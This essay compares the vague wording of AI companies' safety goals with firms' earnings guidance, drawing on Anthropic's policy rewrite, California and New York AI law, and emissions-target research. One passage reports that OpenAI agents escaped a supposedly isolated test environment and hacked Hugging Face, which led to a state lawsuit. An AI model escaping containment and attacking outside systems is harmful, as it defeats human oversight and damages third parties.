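It is harder to establish whether companies prefer such vagueness. Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores may be natural in a field with little experience of managing these risks. There is also no agreed way yet to measure the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe, which could excuse a missing risk figure. But this does not explain why xAI removed a threshold it had already written down, or why a company would make its promise to stop conditional on its competitors.

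## Whether the guidance record carries over to AI safety goals

Some managers of listed companies blur their forecasts because precision could hurt them, and AI companies word their most important safety promises loosely. It is tempting to explain both in the same way. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Managers who fear a penalty for missing a target make the target harder to miss.
2. They do this more than their uncertainty would justify.
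3. AI companies would pay a price for visibly missing a precise safety goal.
4. Their safety goals are vaguer than their knowledge requires.
5. So fear of a visible miss explains part of the vagueness.

This is an argument from analogy, so the conclusion could be false even if the four statements before it are true. AI companies might be vague for some reason other than fear of missing a target.

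### What managers do when they fear a miss

Managers who fear a shortfall make their targets harder to miss, mostly by lowering the forecast rather than making it vaguer. If AI companies behaved the same way, they would publish precise safety goals that were easy to meet.

However, an easy safety goal can be embarrassing to publish. Marlow can forecast $0.90 a share when it expects $1.00, and few people will mind. Suppose an AI developer privately believes that its next model has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year. To leave a cushion, it would have to promise to keep the chance below, say, 3%, and headlines would focus on the 3%. A promise to keep risks "acceptable" avoids publishing such a number. Managers with bad news face a similar problem and tend to give wider forecast ranges.

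This reply works only for goals about the risk itself. Nobody is embarrassed by an easy deadline for publishing a report, so the guidance record predicts that goals of that kind will be set to be easy to meet.

The short-selling experiment suggests that managers are also vaguer than their uncertainty requires. But the experiment gave them a new reason to protect the share price on the day of the forecast without giving them more reason to fear a later miss. Managers who blurred bad news before selling their own shares were also protecting that day's price. The best evidence of deliberate vagueness is therefore about softening bad news, while most of the evidence about fear of a miss is about the cushion managers build into their forecasts. Only the comparison of American and Canadian companies comes close to linking vagueness to penalties.

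An AI company could have both motives, since a numerical safety goal may alarm people both when the company announces it and when the company misses it. This supports the broad conclusion that companies keep safety goals vague because precise ones would hurt them in some way, more than it supports the claim that they fear a visible miss in particular.

### How earnings differ from safety

| | Earnings guidance | AI safety goals |
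|---|---|---|
| Unit | Dollars per share | No agreed unit of risk |
| Results | Accounts that outsiders audit each year | Mostly the company's own reports |
| Repetition | Every quarter or year | Goals change, and catastrophes are rare |
| Outside forecasts | Analysts' consensus | No equivalent |
| Kind of statement | Mostly a forecast | Partly an undertaking |
| Share price | Available every trading day | Several developers are unlisted |

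The lack of repetition would make even a numerical promise about catastrophes hard to test. If a developer promises to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1%, and the true chance is exactly 1%, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the true chance is 5%, the probability is still 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Outsiders could therefore learn little from ten such years about whether the developer had kept its promise. A listed company reports 40 quarterly results in the same period. A developer that declines to state a figure for catastrophic risk thus gives up less falsifiability than one might think. Goals for things it can measure often, such as how long paid experts need to get past its filters, would be more useful to outsiders.

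No outside forecasters predict how an AI company will do on its safety goals, so the company has no consensus to beat and one less reason to set goals below what it expects to achieve. Outsiders also have no benchmark for judging how hard a goal was.

Marlow can miss its earnings forecast because a customer leaves, however hard its managers try. A developer that promises to test its models every six months will usually break the promise only if it gives the work too little priority, so uncertainty is a weaker excuse for vagueness about tests than about earnings. But a promise also obliges the company to act, which a forecast does not, and the action may be expensive. A company could therefore avoid a precise promise to save money, even if nobody would notice a breach.

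Much of the evidence on guidance depends on share prices. Unlisted AI developers may lose employees, customers or private investors after breaking a safety promise, but researchers cannot observe those losses day to day. Google, Meta and Microsoft are listed, but safety goals account for little of the movement in their share prices.

### What California and New York penalize

Two American states have made AI companies' safety frameworks legally binding, which gives the companies a concrete reason to care about the wording. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property damage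 in a single incident.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) proposes a version of the state's RAISE Act with nearly the same rules. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| What both laws penalize | Whether vague wording helps the company |
|---|---|
| Failing to publish a required document | No, unless it is too vague to comply |
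| Failing to comply with its own framework | Yes |
| Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance | Partly, because a vague statement is harder to prove false |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | No |

The second row gives companies a reason to be vague. A state attorney general can check "We will test every model at least every six months" against a date, but "we will test our models regularly" sets no deadline. The laws also excuse a false statement made reasonably and in good faith, but they don't extend that exemption to a company's failure to follow its framework. If a framework promises tests by a certain day and the company finishes three days late, as Anthropic did under its first policy, it has not complied, whatever its intentions. American securities law, by contrast, protects a company whose honest earnings forecast turns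 out wrong.

The fines are small, though. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the rules cover. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with a 10% chance of missing one deadline would face an expected fine of at most $100,000 in California, and probably far less, because the amount depends on how serious the violation is. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while revising the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis, and New York's amendment cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster.

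Companies' frameworks also have to cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds they use and how they decide whether safeguards are adequate. California requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" these topics. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which looks stricter, although the law firm Morrison Foerster treats the required frameworks as identical. New York is also creating an office that can add reporting and publication requirements, which it could do if companies wrote frameworks that committed them to very little.

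A company can also limit legal risk by keeping precise goals out of the binding document. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic described its Roadmap goals as non-binding so that missing one would not violate SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

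That is possible, but the timing counts somewhat against it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says he began pushing for it in February 2025, about seven months before SB 53 became law. Separating the documents could also make a company more precise, since it can put dates and figures in a voluntary document at less legal risk. A misleading claim to have met a safety goal could still break the rule on false statements.

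Vague promises can lead to lawsuits too. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he claims that OpenAI had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that its agents were escaping. Bonta sued even though "strict" has no numerical threshold.

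California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct the state describes as risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

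These are allegations, and the case began with a cyberattack, not a missed deadline. A company that fears this kind of lawsuit has more reason to avoid sweeping reassurances than to avoid precise goals. A narrow promise it knows it can keep might even be safer.

### What happened when companies missed emissions targets

Climate targets show how companies may behave when a miss is easy to define but does them little harm. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 companies with targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The targets had an end date and a measurable reduction, averaging about 24%, so they were more precise than most safety goals at AI companies.

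| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

The data came from CDP, which collects companies' climate disclosures. A target "disappeared" if the company had not reported achieving it and stopped reporting on it before the 2021 survey. The sample excludes companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether. Some companies had replaced the target with a more ambitious one for a later year. But for targets on total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could calculate the results from the companies' own figures, and 63.2% of the companies whose targets disappeared would have missed them. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of them.

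The failures drew little attention. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged missing them. The media covered three of the failures. On average, share prices, media sentiment and environmental ratings did not fall significantly after a company missed its target, and shareholders did not submit significantly more environmental proposals. Announcing the targets, however, had improved media sentiment and environmental ratings.

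The three companies in the news had all admitted missing their targets. Two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, had abnormal returns of −5.8% and −4.2% from the day before the news articles to ten days after, and both received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are too few to show that the coverage caused the falls, but they suggest that admitting a miss may hurt a company more than letting a target disappear.

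The public response to missed emissions targets casts serious doubt on the claim that AI companies would be punished for missing a safety goal. If the public responds to missed safety goals the same way, companies have little to fear, and fear cannot explain why their goals are vague. They could set precise goals, take credit for them and quietly drop the ones they were going to miss.

AI companies may attract more attention than the average company in that sample, where targets disappeared less often at companies with more media coverage of their emissions. But targets disappeared at 34% of companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dropping a target may be easier than meeting it when companies are under more pressure. Greater scrutiny of AI companies might therefore lead to both more abandoned goals and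 more achieved ones.

A precise promise can also be costly as soon as a company makes it. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall, especially when the company's disclosures were more credible. (An earlier paper by the same researchers found no significant reaction, but that test covered only 90 companies.) Investors may have expected the credible companies to spend money on keeping their promises. An AI company might likewise avoid a firm safety promise because it would worry investors immediately, even if the company was confident of keeping it.

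Companies act on the penalty they expect, which may differ from the one they would face. Managers who had never given earnings guidance expected worse consequences from giving it than managers who had. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has said that falling short of its Roadmap goals would "reflect poorly" on it. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to keep employees working towards those goals. So AI companies probably expect a missed goal to hurt their reputation, but there is little evidence that it would do them lasting harm.

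### Whether companies know enough to be more precise

Honest uncertainty could explain much of the vagueness about risk, because a company that cannot show whether a risk is high or low cannot honestly give a narrow figure. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping people build chemical or biological weapons was low. Karnofsky says that more than nine months later, after work that included a large randomized trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

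But many useful promises don't require a company to estimate risk. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or funding for its Roadmap goals, or to asking its board for approval before releasing models above a certain capability. OpenAI made this kind of promise when it pledged 20% of its computing power to superalignment. A company can judge whether it can keep such promises far better than it can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

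An AI company may not know whether keeping its promises will be worthwhile. Karnofsky describes how Anthropic's old policy encouraged a concentrated effort to stop anyone from stealing its models, including limits on how much data could leave its systems. He worries that this drew effort away from less glamorous security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack. A fixed staffing promise could likewise keep people away from more useful work if priorities changed.

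The claim that AI companies know enough to set more precise goals is most convincing for promises that would be easy to keep and useful in almost any circumstances, such as publishing the results of the same tests on fixed dates. It is much less convincing for demanding promises about what a company will do several years from now.

### Why Anthropic moved from commitments to goals

Karnofsky gives several reasons for the change, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He thinks a rigid promise helps only if the people who write it can predict what will be needed. The old policy's requirement to make models resistant to misuse was demanding but achievable, and he believes it got departments with other priorities to work together on filters. The protections the policy implied for more capable models stopped creating urgency because they were so far out of reach that Anthropic could have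 put them in place in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by doing something close to it.

He also argues that a pause by one company would do little good while competitors carried on. Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They point out that the old promise was less firm than it looked, because a clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

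Karnofsky's account of how the old rules affected risk assessments is most relevant to the argument from guidance. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have required it to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not crossed one, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Managers who have published an earnings forecast face a similar temptation to manage earnings to meet it.

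This shows that a precise rule can deter a company, but the company was afraid of having to keep its promise. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $1 billion, and the embarrassment of breaking a promise to pause would cost it $100 million. The developer has an obvious reason not to promise a pause, and most of that reason would remain even if nobody could detect a breach. An earnings forecast does not require Marlow to spend anything, so earnings guidance is not a close parallel.

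Mowshowitz thinks the old levels were meant to bind Anthropic. The company would have to keep its promises even when that became expensive, or admit that it had not. He thinks a company that only has to convince itself that a model is safe can always do so if enough is at stake. He also doubts that a company that cannot name any red lines has thought hard enough about the dangers.

His objection exposes a weakness in Karnofsky's case. When a company replaces a threshold with a "strong argument", the pressure to reach a convenient answer remains and can influence the argument, where outsiders may find it harder to detect. Karnofsky answers that employees can describe risks more honestly in a report if an unwelcome conclusion does not automatically stop the company's work. Both effects are plausible. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit real constraints than to leave in place a promise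 the company would not follow, but they also worry that Anthropic will be evaluating itself.

Karnofsky helped design both the old approach and the new one, so he is not neutral. Still, some of what he says is awkward for Anthropic, which makes it more believable. He describes outside review of its risk reports as high-stakes, partly because a reviewer could criticise the company unreasonably and Anthropic would struggle to reply without revealing confidential information. This fear of public judgement helps explain why the company made outside review mandatory only in limited circumstances. He adds that Anthropic intends to obtain such reviews earlier than it has to.

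The burden of keeping a promise therefore explains Anthropic's retreat from pausing better than fear of a visible miss does. Fear of a miss more plausibly explains why the company keeps control of the grading. There is much less evidence about motives at the other companies, whose employees have not given comparable accounts.

### Predictions that could test the argument

If AI companies behave like managers giving earnings guidance, they are likely to set easy targets, back away from them when their rivals do, and become less precise when the news is bad. Only 12 companies had published safety frameworks by early 2026, too few for researchers to repeat the large statistical studies of guidance. But each company issues many documents, and new laws will create more. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and to justify any material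 change to their frameworks within 30 days.

A company that sets easier goals than it claims will meet them more often than it predicted. Suppose it publishes ten goals and gives each a 70% chance of success. If the goals are independent and the estimates honest, it should meet all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). A perfect record would therefore suggest that the goals were easier than the company claimed or that it graded them leniently. An outside grader could help determine which. Missing goals at roughly the stated rate would be evidence against the company having set easy targets. Anthropic has closed too few goals so far for this test to be conclusive.

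Some firms permanently stopped giving quarterly guidance during the pandemic, when so many others were giving none that stopping attracted little suspicion. Williams and Freund fear something similar in AI, with companies using Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Four leading companies have already weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, but they may have done so because of competition rather than to hide anything, since a company that pauses alone can fall behind its rivals.

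Promises that are easy to keep would provide a better test. A promise to publish test results costs little and barely slows a company down. If companies drop such promises soon after a prominent rival does, and those with the worst records are the quickest to follow, they are probably using the rival as an excuse. If they drop only the burdensome promises, competition is the better explanation. If companies restored their pledges once rivals agreed to the same terms, that would also count against the rival being an excuse.

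If the guidance record carries over, AI companies will report bad safety results less precisely than good ones. Researchers could check this by following the same test through successive models. Exact percentages when a model does well and phrases such as "some concerning behaviour" when it does badly would support the prediction, especially if the company used the same number of trials each time. Equally exact reporting of good and bad results would count against it. The test needs to stay the same because a company may be genuinely less sure about a new danger that it has only just started to measure. xAI's removal of thresholds that its model had exceeded fits the prediction, while Anthropic's admission that it had finished an evaluation three days late does not.

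None of these tests fully separates fear of being proved wrong from reluctance to take on the obligations of a promise. Asking companies for forecasts would come closer. A developer could forecast that outsiders will find between two and five ways past its filters in the coming year. The forecast would not oblige it to delay a model or hire anyone, and it would resemble earnings guidance much more closely than a safety pledge does. If companies that already track such figures refused to forecast them even when doing so would not help attackers, fear of a visible miss would become a much better explanation. Anthropic's published confidence in some of its Roadmap goals is slight evidence against that explanation.
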